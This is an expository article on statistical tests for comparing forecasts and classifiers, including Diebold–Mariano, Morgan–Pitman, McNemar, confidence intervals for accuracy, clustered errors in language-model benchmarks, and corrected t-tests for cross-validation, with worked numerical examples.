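*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare neural networks with a simple forecast that the S&P 500 share index will close tomorrow at the same level as today. Over 966 test days, the simple forecast had an RMSE of 53.16 points. The average prediction of ten LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, had an RMSE of 53.90, and the average of ten simpler recurrent networks had 53.71. The test statistics were 1.35 for the LSTMs and 1.15 for the simpler networks, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.25.

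A confidence interval suggests that the test set is large enough to rule out a large advantage for the LSTMs, although Sitaula and Opitz conclude that it is too small to show any meaningful difference. The simple forecast's mean squared error was 2,826, and the LSTMs' was 79.5 higher. Dividing that difference by the test statistic, 1.35, gives a standard error of about 59. Assuming that the loss differences are uncorrelated from day to day, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −36 to 195, so the LSTMs could plausibly be about 1% better at most. This limit is useful because Sitaula and Opitz argue that flawed evaluations can make such networks look 30% to 40% better than the simple forecast.

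### Forecasts or models

Diebold, one of the test's two inventors, complains in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that much of the literature uses the test to compare models, although its purpose was to compare forecasts. The forecasts could come from a survey or a panel of experts, with no model available to examine. If the analyst does have the models and the data, Diebold argues, simpler and more convincing tests that use the full sample are available.

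This is a strong objection in linear regression, where a nested F-test uses all the data and a held-out comparison throws much of it away. It is weaker for random forests and neural networks, because their training errors are too low by an unknown amount and no equally simple full-sample test exists. In a comment on the article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) argue that a key reason to use out-of-sample tests is that they protect against data mining, in which researchers try many specifications and report the one that fits best. The tests lose this protection if the researcher also chooses models by their held-out results.

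Diebold's distinction still matters for interpreting the result. A significant Diebold–Mariano statistic shows that one series of forecasts was more accurate than another by more than chance would explain. It is much weaker evidence that the model behind the more accurate forecasts describes the economy better, or that its training procedure would do better again on other data.

### Comparing the variances of the errors

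Dividing one model's error variance by the other's and using an F table is wrong when the errors are correlated. In 1939, Morgan and Pitman independently found a way round this. Let *A* and *B* be the two models' errors on the same case. Then

Cov(*A* + *B*, *A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) − Var(*B*),

because the two cross terms cancel. The variances are therefore equal exactly when the sum and the difference of the errors are uncorrelated. The analyst calculates both for each case, finds their correlation *ρ*, and tests it with

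t = *ρ*√[(*n* − 2)/(1 − *ρ*²)],

which has *n* − 2 degrees of freedom if the errors are normal.

Suppose two models' errors on the same 200 cases have standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.3 and a correlation of 0.9. The variances are 9 and 10.89, so the covariance between the sum and difference of the errors is −1.89. The sum has a variance of 37.71 and the difference has a variance of 2.07, so *ρ* = −1.89/√(37.71 × 2.07) = −0.21. The absolute value of t is then about 3.1, with a p-value of about 0.002. On the same data, the unpaired variance ratio of 1.21 gives a p-value of about 0.18.

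Most of that gain comes from pairing, which the paired test on squared errors also uses. The product of *A* + *B* and *A* − *B* is *A*² − *B*², the difference between the squared errors, so the two tests check the same hypothesis if both models' errors average zero. With normal errors, the paired test on squared errors would typically give a t of about 3.0 in this example, so the Morgan–Pitman test adds very little.

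### Arratia and colleagues' robust version

Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues (2025), in *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances*, propose using the test to choose between machine-learning models, mainly nested ones. They prefer a network with fewer inputs if it has the same error variance as the full network.

They first deal with heavy tails, which can give the original test too many false positives. When *A* + *B* is extreme, *A* − *B* tends to be more spread out as well, even if the two are uncorrelated. Arratia and colleagues therefore regress the difference on the sum and use a robust standard error for the slope, known as HC4. It enlarges each squared residual by dividing it by (1 − *h*)ᵈ, where *h* is the case's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance of its *A* + *B* from the average. The exponent *d* is *h* divided by the average leverage, up to a maximum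 of 4. With 200 cases the average leverage is 0.01, so a case with a leverage of 0.10 has an exponent of 4 and its squared residual counts 1/0.9⁴ = 1.52 times as much. (The printed formula for *h* contains an inverse that would make it larger than 1, which looks like a slip.)

In 10,000 simulated comparisons of two normal samples with 1,000 cases each, the test had a false positive rate of 5.24%. Arratia and colleagues also report a power of 96% but don't state how large the difference in variance was, so the figure is hard to interpret. Because the samples were normal, the simulations don't measure the test's robustness to heavy tails.

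Their next simulations do have heavy-tailed noise. They generated 1,000 cases with eight inputs, only four of which affected the outcome, and trained networks on different sets of inputs. The p-values compare each smaller network with the full one:

| Inputs to the network | MSE, correlated inputs | p-value | MSE, independent inputs | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All eight | 6.447 | – | 7.587 | – |
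| The four relevant ones | 6.461 | 0.88 | 7.541 | 0.088 |
| Three relevant, three irrelevant | 6.837 | 0.002 | 8.173 | 0.046 |
| The four irrelevant ones | 7.354 | < 0.001 | 9.096 | < 0.001 |

At the 0.05 level, the test identified the right set of inputs both times. It also agreed with the F-test on polynomial regressions, where the true relationship was quadratic. Both tests rejected a straight-line model in favour of the quadratic one and found no significant gain from adding cubic terms.

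These results are encouraging, but they come from a few datasets, and the rule for choosing models has a flaw. Arratia and colleagues assume that a larger model can't have a higher error variance than a smaller one nested in it, so that any significant difference favours the larger. That is true of the best possible versions of the two models, but once trained, the larger network can have the higher variance because useless inputs add noise. In the simulation with independent inputs, the full network did slightly worse than the one with four relevant inputs. An analyst therefore has to check which variance is larger before interpreting a rejection.

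Treating a non-significant difference as no difference is also risky. Using data on Boston house prices, Arratia and colleagues removed up to five of a network's ten inputs. They recommended removing four, which left a network whose variance was not significantly different from the full network's (p = 0.96). But the network without three inputs had a mean squared error of 0.035, about 13% higher than the full network's 0.031, and that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.31). A test that can miss a 13% difference is weak evidence that removing inputs doesn't reduce accuracy. A confidence interval for the change in error would show how much accuracy the smaller model might lose.

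### Bias and shared training rows

A variance measures how far errors spread around their own average, so it ignores any constant error. The mean squared error includes both:

mean squared error = variance + (average error)².

If a model's price predictions for houses all fall by £20,000, its error variance stays the same. Arratia and colleagues recommend testing for bias as well. In one of their simulations, a model consisting of a single artificial neuron had an error variance of 0.292 but a mean squared error of 0.444, so bias accounted for about a third of the mean squared error. A paired test on squared errors would cover both bias and variance. Comparing variances makes more sense if the user can estimate each model's average error on separate data and subtract it from the predictions before using them.

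The independence of the residuals is a harder problem. Arratia and colleagues reject cross-validated residuals because many of them come from the same trained model. Instead, they draw a bootstrap sample of the data, train a model on it, and keep the residual for just one case that the sample left out. They then repeat this with a new sample for each residual. (Their account of the experiments also mentions ten-fold cross-validation, so it isn't entirely clear how the two fit together.)

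Giving every residual its own model removes one source of dependence, but the models are still trained on the same data. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct rows, so any two samples share about 40% of the dataset's rows. One unusual house will influence about 63% of the models. A case that supplies a test residual for one model is also in the training data for most of the others.

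Even a weak correlation between residuals matters when there are many of them, as it does with training runs that share tuned settings. With 1,000 residuals, a correlation of only 0.001 between each pair doubles the variance of their average.

Arratia and colleagues tested the residuals for independence, and no test was significant at the 0.05 level. But these tests can't rule out dependence that comes from using the same dataset. Suppose chance features of one dataset raise all the models' predictions by the same amount. Within that dataset the shift is constant, so it produces no correlation between residuals. Detecting it would require collecting a new dataset and repeating the whole procedure.

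For two fixed models, the analyst can avoid the problem by testing both on a separate set of independent cases. The robust Morgan–Pitman test is then a reasonable choice for comparing the spread of the errors in large samples. For comparing overall accuracy, the paired loss test is simpler and doesn't require a separate check for bias.

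## Testing accuracy on a fixed test set

For a classifier, the loss on each case is either 0 or 1, so the paired test for regression losses also works for accuracy. In the example with 1,000 held-out cases, classifier A got 870 right and classifier B got 850. Only A was right on 60 cases, and only B was right on 40. The null hypothesis is that these two trained classifiers are equally accurate over all cases of this kind. The p-value ranges from 0.045 to 0.20, depending on the test.

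### Overlapping intervals

The standard error is 1.06 percentage points for A's accuracy and 1.13 for B's. The 95% confidence intervals run from 84.9% to 89.1% for A and from 82.8% to 87.2% for B. They overlap by more than 2 points, and many readers would conclude that there is no evidence of a difference.

That conclusion doesn't follow, even when each classifier has its own test cases. Suppose two intervals are equally wide and only just touch. The gap between the scores is then 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. The variances of independent scores add, so the difference has a standard error only √2 = 1.41 times as large as each score's. The gap is 3.92/1.41 = 2.77 times its own standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.006. Intervals can therefore overlap noticeably when the difference is significant. (The reverse can't happen with these formulas. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference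 is significant.)

If we ignore the pairing of A's and B's results, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is √(1.06² + 1.13²) = 1.55 points. The 2-point gap is 1.29 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.20.

### The standard error of a paired difference

Let *d* be A's result minus B's on one case, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then *d* is 1 on 60 cases, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 900, and it averages 20/1,000 = 0.02. Its square is 1 on the 100 cases where the classifiers disagree, so *d*² averages 0.1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or 0.1 − 0.0004 = 0.0996. In general,

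standard error = √[(*D* − *G*²)/*n*],

where *D* is the share of cases on which only one classifier is right and *G* is the gap in accuracy. Here the standard error is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.00 point. The difference is 2.0 ± 1.96 points, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96, and the p-value is 0.045.

The variance formula for paired regression losses also gives a standard error of 1.00 point, using the correlation of 0.59 between A's and B's results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests, Miller (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences and these correlations, because readers can't work them out from the accuracies. With accuracies of 87% and 85% on 1,000 cases, the disagreements could be anything from 20 against 0 (a p-value of about two in a million) to 150 against 130 (a p-value of 0.23).

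Many publications do not report the correlations. When *evalci* reanalysed nine language models' published scores, it had to use unpaired tests because only the overall accuracies were public. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases, based on more than 100,000 pairs of language models, is that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The rule works well for A and B (1.00 against 1.06), but it comes from language models of similar accuracy, and other kinds of classifier may agree more or less often.

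### McNemar's test and a p-value close to 0.05

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the cases where the classifiers disagree. If they are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, so the 100 disagreements should behave like 100 tosses of a fair coin. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (60 − 40)²/100 = 4.

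Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.046. A common variant, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring it, which gives a statistic of 19²/100 = 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057. The exact version doubles the probability of getting 60 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which also gives 0.057. The mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of getting exactly 60.

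| Test | p-value |
|---|---:|
| Unpaired comparison | 0.20 |
| Paired difference | 0.045 |
| McNemar, uncorrected | 0.046 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.046 |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 0.057 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.057 |

The versions of McNemar's test give different results because the counts are whole numbers. With 100 disagreements, the uncorrected test rejects the null hypothesis at a split of 60 to 40, which gives it a false positive rate of 5.7%. The exact test requires 61 to 39 and has a rate of 3.5%, and no cut-off gives exactly 5%. The exact test is the better choice when there are few disagreements, say under 25, because the chi-squared approximation is poor there. With fewer than six disagreements, even the exact test can't give a p-value as low as 0.05, because a split of 5 to 0 gives 2/32, or 0.0625.

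The researcher should choose a version before seeing the results, but the choice shouldn't change the conclusion much. P-values of 0.046 and 0.057 are practically the same evidence. If B had also been right on one of A's 60 cases, the uncorrected p-value would have been 0.056. A sensible report would state that A was 2 points ahead, with an interval from about 0 to 4 points, and that A is probably better but perhaps by very little. Even if the true gap is 2 points, a test on another 1,000 cases would give a significant result only about half the time.

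Reasonable analyses can also disagree more widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI peer reviews of scientific papers. One comparison was between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 on the factual correctness of their criticisms. A paired analysis, which first averaged each reviewer's results on each paper, gave a p-value of 0.046. A mixed model, which analysed each criticism separately and allowed for some papers being harder to review, gave a p-value below 0.001. The study attributes this to the mixed model's greater power. That may be right, but the model does not allow the gap between reviewers to vary from paper to paper. If the gap does vary, the smaller p-value overstates the evidence.

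### Intervals for a single accuracy

If a model gets 50 out of 50 cases right, the usual standard error is √(1 × 0/50) = 0, and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. This can't be right, because a model with a true accuracy of 97% would get a perfect score on about one in five such tests.

The problem is that the normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy. The Wilson interval instead tries out each possible true accuracy *p*, and keeps it if the observed accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. For a perfect score on 50 cases, the condition is

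1 − *p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50).

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives 1 − *p* ≤ 0.077*p*, so *p* must be at least 92.9%. For an observed accuracy *a*, the two limits are

[*a* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, without the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which the probability of doing at least as well as the observed result is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which the probability of doing no better is 2.5%. For 50 out of 50, the lower limit solves *p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, which again gives 92.9%.

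| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 870 of 1,000 | 85% to 89% | 85% to 89% | 85% to 89% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it about 95% of the time on average, but can do so less often for particular accuracies. Suppose the true accuracy is 99.7% and the test set has 50 cases. After a single mistake, the Wilson interval ends at 99.6%, so it contains the true accuracy only when the model makes no mistakes, which happens 86% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval also contains it after one mistake, and therefore contains it 99% of the time. A researcher who needs a guarantee, for example about a rare but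 dangerous error, should use Clopper–Pearson.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

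The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals. Wilson intervals don't assume a distribution for the true accuracy, so they are an easier default for a single accuracy.

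Miller recommends the normal formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works there. But they argue that nobody knows in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take almost no extra effort. This argument is convincing for a single accuracy, because standard software already includes the Wilson interval. For paired differences on small tests, they found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried had poor coverage, and the paired Bayesian version takes more work. Reporting the exact McNemar p-value with the two counts of disagreements is a simple alternative.

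### The bootstrap and the sign-flip test

To get a bootstrap interval for the gap between A and B, the researcher redraws the 1,000 test cases perhaps 10,000 times, keeping both classifiers' results for each case together. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the interval. Here it would be roughly 0 to 4 points, the same as the formula gives. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions.

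The bootstrap is more useful for scores that aren't simple averages, such as F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. But the bootstrap can't make up for a small sample. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow for both accuracy and F1.

The bootstrap fails completely when every result is the same, because every resample is then the same too. Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, tested programs that plan how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought. One program found the known route for none of 190 molecules, and its published bootstrap interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, while the Wilson interval goes up to 2.0%. Several other programs scored 0.5% or 1.1%, which is one or two molecules, so there is no good evidence that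 the program with no successes was worse than those.

The sign-flip test is a permutation test for paired results. If it makes no difference which model produced which result on a case, then *d* was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The researcher randomly keeps or flips the sign of each case's *d*, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the real one, with the real one included in the count. When there are 12 cases or fewer, *evalci* tries every possible pattern of signs instead of sampling them at random.

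For right-or-wrong answers, sign flips matter only on questions where the models disagree, and each of those flips has probability one half. The sign-flip test is then the same as the exact McNemar test, and its p-value for A and B is 0.057 apart from simulation error. Unlike McNemar's test, it also works for partial marks, but its null hypothesis then requires the score differences to be symmetric around zero, which is stricter than equal average scores. If A gains a little on most questions and loses a lot on a few, the averages can be equal while the differences are not symmetric, and the p-value is then only approximately right. This rarely matters with hundreds of questions, but it can with 20.

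### Questions that come in groups

All of these methods assume independent cases. Suppose the 1,000 cases are blood cells from 100 patients, ten from each. If A does better than B on one of a patient's cells, it may well do better on the others. When groups are the same size, the variance of the average is larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same group. With a correlation of 0.2 between the differences, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises from 1.00 to 1.67 points, and the p-value from 0.045 to 0.23. This matters far more than the choice between versions of McNemar's test.

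Language-model benchmarks often have such groups, for example several questions about one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The researcher subtracts the overall average from each question's score, adds up these deviations within each group, and then calculates

clustered SE = √(sum of the squared group totals) / *n*.

If scores in the same group tend to be high or low together, the deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The same formula works for comparing two models, using the paired differences in place of the scores.

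The number of groups of related questions can matter more than the total number of questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual confidence intervals stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

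Clustered methods are also unreliable when a test has few groups, because they use only those groups to estimate how much groups vary. When Qiu used a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, the intervals from ten templates contained the true score 85% of the time. On a software-repair benchmark, resampling whole code repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, since every resample of a single repository is identical. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found clustered standard errors unreliable on small simulated tests.

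Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other results, such as earlier models' scores on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. On the mathematics problems the correlation was about 0.74, so for ten variants per template the factor was √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8. The wider intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on the tests built from fewer templates, but coverage was as low as 76% for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The mathematics results come from a single model, so another model could need a different correlation.

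### Repeated answers

Ten answers from a language model to each of 100 questions form 100 groups of ten, not 1,000 independent results. The simplest correct analysis is to average the answers to each question and treat the 100 averages as the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats several wordings of the same question similarly, by resampling whole questions in its bootstrap. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

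Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. In an example by Miller, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and this randomness accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 1/4. Averaging two answers per question therefore reduces the total by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used a statistical model of how success rates vary between tasks, and the model's estimates from five trials per task tracked those from 80 trials.

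Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, even though this takes less computation than averaging several answers to each question. In the same example with true-or-false questions, a model that always gives its more likely answer would be right every time on half the questions and wrong every time on the rest. The variance would still be 1/4, but it would all come from differences between questions, so averaging more answers couldn't reduce it. Changing the temperature can also change the true accuracy.

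*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions, called "benchmark accuracy", from accuracy on all similar questions, called "generalized accuracy". The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication.

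Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalized linear mixed models. These estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and use the two to calculate the chance of a right answer. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did. The added precision comes from extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between questions, so comparing the result with a simple average is a useful check.

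The mixed models can also show whether to add questions or collect more answers to the same ones. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions, so new questions would help more. The pattern was reversed on questions about logical fallacies, so repeated answers would be more useful there.

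### How many cases a comparison needs

A paired comparison is significant at the 5% level when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap will exceed that 80% of the time if the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Putting in the formula for the paired standard error and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.80² × (*D* − *G*²)/*G*².

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of cases, detecting a true gap of 2 points with 80% power takes about 1,950 cases. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 7,850, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. With a separate test set for each classifier, detecting the 2-point gap would take about 4,700 cases per set. The researcher has to estimate the disagreement rate from earlier results or a small pilot, and doubling that rate roughly doubles the number of cases needed. If the cases come in groups, the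 researcher should also multiply the number of cases by the design effect.

Miller uses a more general version of the formula that allows several answers per question. In one example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. In another, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A researcher who can't add questions can use the formula to find the smallest detectable gap, then decide whether the test is worth running. With 10% disagreement and one answer per question, a 500-question benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

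A test set that is too small also exaggerates the gaps it detects. With 1,000 cases and 10% disagreement, an observed gap has to reach 1.96 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1 point, the result is significant about 17% of the time, and nearly every significant result shows a lead of about twice the true gap or more.

### Stopping when the result looks significant

Labeling more cases and testing again after a p-value of 0.057 raises the false positive rate above 5%. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and a researcher tests them on 1,000 cases, then adds another 1,000 only if the first result isn't significant. The second test gives another chance of a false positive, which raises the overall rate from 5% to about 8.3%. The increase is less than another 5 points because the second test reuses the first 1,000 cases. Checking after every 100 cases up to 1,000, and stopping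 at the first p-value below 0.05, gives a false positive rate of about 19%. With no limit on the number of cases, the researcher would eventually get a significant result even if the classifiers were equally accurate.

A researcher who wants to look at the results early can plan for it. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials in which the researcher fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter cut-off than usual at each one. The paper uses Pocock's version, which has the same cut-off at every look. For ten looks, a p-value cut-off of about 0.01 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. A p-value of 0.046 at the last look would then not be significant, although it would be if the researcher had looked only once, at the end.

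Stopping early can save a lot of computation when a rough answer is enough. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, Arviv and colleagues found that stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points reduced computation by 80%. Their method assumes independent cases, so the researcher should put the cases in random order before testing. If the easy ones come first, an early result describes only those. Stopping because one model is far ahead also tends to exaggerate its lead, even with the stricter cut-off, because the researcher is more likely to stop when chance has widened the lead.

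## Testing results from cross-validation

Holding out a separate test set leaves fewer cases for training. If a researcher holds out 40 of 200 labelled patients, a measured accuracy of 80% still has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Cross-validation produces a held-out result for every patient by training several models on overlapping parts of the data. But the overlap makes the results correlated, so the ordinary paired t-test can give far too many false positives.

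### How K-fold cross-validation works

To compare two learning algorithms, A and B, a researcher

1. shuffles the cases and divides them into *K* equal parts, called folds (*K* is usually 5 or 10);
2. sets one fold aside and trains both algorithms on the other folds;
3. tests both models on the fold set aside, and subtracts B's accuracy from A's;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been the test fold once, and averages the *K* differences.

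With 2,000 cases and ten folds, each algorithm produces ten models, each trained on 1,800 cases and tested on the other 200. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the proof that the average error across folds is an unbiased estimate of an algorithm's expected error when trained on 1,800 cases. This estimate is usually slightly higher than the error of a final model trained on all 2,000.

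Researchers usually discard the ten models trained in ten-fold cross-validation, so they mostly present the result as evidence about the learning algorithm rather than a fixed model.

### Why results from different folds are correlated

With ten folds, any two training sets have eight of their nine folds in common, and every test fold is also in the training data of the other nine models. Suppose the 2,000 cases include a few odd ones that mislead algorithm B. Nearly all of B's models will learn from them, so A's lead will be too large in nearly every fold. The researcher can't detect this by comparing the folds, because nearly all of them have the same error.

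Let each difference have variance σ², and let any two have correlation *ρ*. When we subtract one difference from another, the part they share cancels, which leaves a variance of 2σ²(1 − *ρ*). The sample variance *S*² is half the average squared gap between pairs of results, so its expected value is

E(*S*²) = σ²(1 − *ρ*).

The shared part doesn't cancel when we average the results, so the true variance of the average follows the same formula as for training runs that share tuned settings. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, this variance is 0.19σ². The ordinary t-test estimates it as *S*²/*K*, which averages 0.09σ², less than half the true value.

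We could correct for this if we knew *ρ*, but the ten results give us only an average and a spread, which aren't enough to estimate the three unknowns: the true difference, σ² and *ρ*. We would expect a sample standard deviation of 0.025 if σ is 0.025 and *ρ* is zero, but also if σ is 0.035 and *ρ* is 0.5. The standard error of the average is 0.008 in the first case and 0.026 in the second.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that using the individual losses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are *n* cases, with *m* in each fold. Let *v* be the variance of one loss, *ω* the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and *γ* the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation average is then

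[*v* + (*m* − 1)*ω* + (*n* − *m*)*γ*]/*n*.

The proof first shows that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two losses. If the average loss is *μ*, the three kinds of product have expected values of *v* + *μ*², *ω* + *μ*² and *γ* + *μ*². To match the formula, their total weights must be 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*. These add up to 1, but the *μ*² terms cancel only if the weights add up to 0, so no estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

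This doesn't rule out useful estimates that rely on assumptions or come from a different procedure. The bias also isn't always large. In simulated linear regressions with 30 inputs, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds mattered mainly in small samples. But when they added outliers, it contributed about as much to the total variance as the variance of the losses, even with 20 cases per weight.

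Repeating cross-validation with new random folds doesn't help estimate the variance, because every repetition uses the same cases. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) makes the same point. The usual estimate includes variation from the held-out cases but misses the covariance from shared training cases, however many times the researcher reshuffles.

### The corrected t-test

Suppose that A leads B by 0.02 (2 percentage points) on average over ten folds, and that the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.025. The ordinary test gives

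t = 0.02/(0.025/√10) = 2.53,

with 9 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.03.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a larger standard error to allow for the choice of training set. For *J* differences, the corrected statistic is

t = (average difference) / √[(1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁)*S*²],

where *n*₁ is the number of training cases and *n*₂ is the number of test cases in each split. With ten folds, *n*₂/*n*₁ is 1/9. The standard error rises from 0.0079 to 0.0115, t falls to 1.74, and the p-value becomes about 0.12.

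The correction assumes that *ρ* equals the share of the data in each test set, here a tenth. That makes some sense for the repeated random splits it was designed for, because two random test sets of this size will have about a tenth of their cases in common. In a single ten-fold cross-validation, the test folds have no cases in common, so all the correlation comes from training and the assumption is just a rule of thumb. The test gives too many false positives if the true correlation is higher than assumed, and loses power if it is lower.

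Now suppose that the researcher repeats the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times with new folds, and the 300 differences have the same average and standard deviation as before:

| Calculation | Standard error | t | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, 10 results | 0.0079 | 2.53 | 0.03 |
| Corrected, 10 results | 0.0115 | 1.74 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary, 300 results | 0.0014 | 13.9 | far below 0.001 |
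| Corrected, 300 results | 0.0085 | 2.36 | 0.02 |

The ordinary test treats the 300 results as independent, so the evidence looks overwhelming even though every result comes from the same 2,000 cases. With enough repetitions, almost any difference would be significant under this test. The corrected t can't rise above 2.4 in this example, because 1/*J* shrinks towards zero with more repetitions while 1/9 stays fixed.

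The corrected p-value still falls from 0.12 to 0.02 with repetition. Repetition removes some of the random variation from how the folds were drawn, but part of the fall comes from using 299 degrees of freedom, which overstates how precisely 300 correlated results can estimate the variance. With 9 degrees of freedom, the p-value would be 0.04. A researcher should therefore fix the number of repetitions in advance.

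### The 5×2 tests

Dietterich's 5×2 t-test uses two folds, so the two training sets don't overlap. The researcher splits the data in half at random, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other, and does this five times. If *Aᵣ* and *Bᵣ* are the two differences in accuracy from repetition *r*, their sample variance is

*Sᵣ*² = (*Aᵣ* − *Bᵣ*)²/2,

and the test statistic is

t = *A*₁ / √[(*S*₁² + *S*₂² + *S*₃² + *S*₄² + *S*₅²)/5],

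with 5 degrees of freedom.

The numerator uses only one of the ten differences, which greatly reduces the test's power and makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the two differences are 0.03 and 0.01 in all five repetitions. If *A*₁ is 0.03, then t is 2.12 and the p-value is about 0.09. If the researcher labels the halves the other way round, t is 0.71 and the p-value is about 0.5.

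Alpaydin's combined F-test, from 1999, uses all ten differences:

F = Σ(*Aᵣ*² + *Bᵣ*²) / (2Σ*Sᵣ*²),

with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 2.5 whichever way the researcher labels the halves, and the p-value is 0.16. This test generally has more power than the 5×2 t-test, but it still estimates the noise from only five pairs, so F has to reach 4.74 to be significant. Both tests also train every model on half the data.

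### How often published tests ignore fold dependence

In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) searched biomedical journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies published between June 2020 and June 2025. They found 1,875 studies that compared the performance of models. More than half did not clearly report a test or a confidence interval, and many others did not base their tests on cross-validation folds or did not explain their method. That left 210 studies with a clearly described test on fold results.

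In 204 of the 210 studies (97%), the test did not account for dependence between folds. The most common tests were the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences but also assumes that they are independent. Four of the other six studies used the corrected t-test. Zeng and colleagues admit that some of their own earlier papers contain the same mistake.

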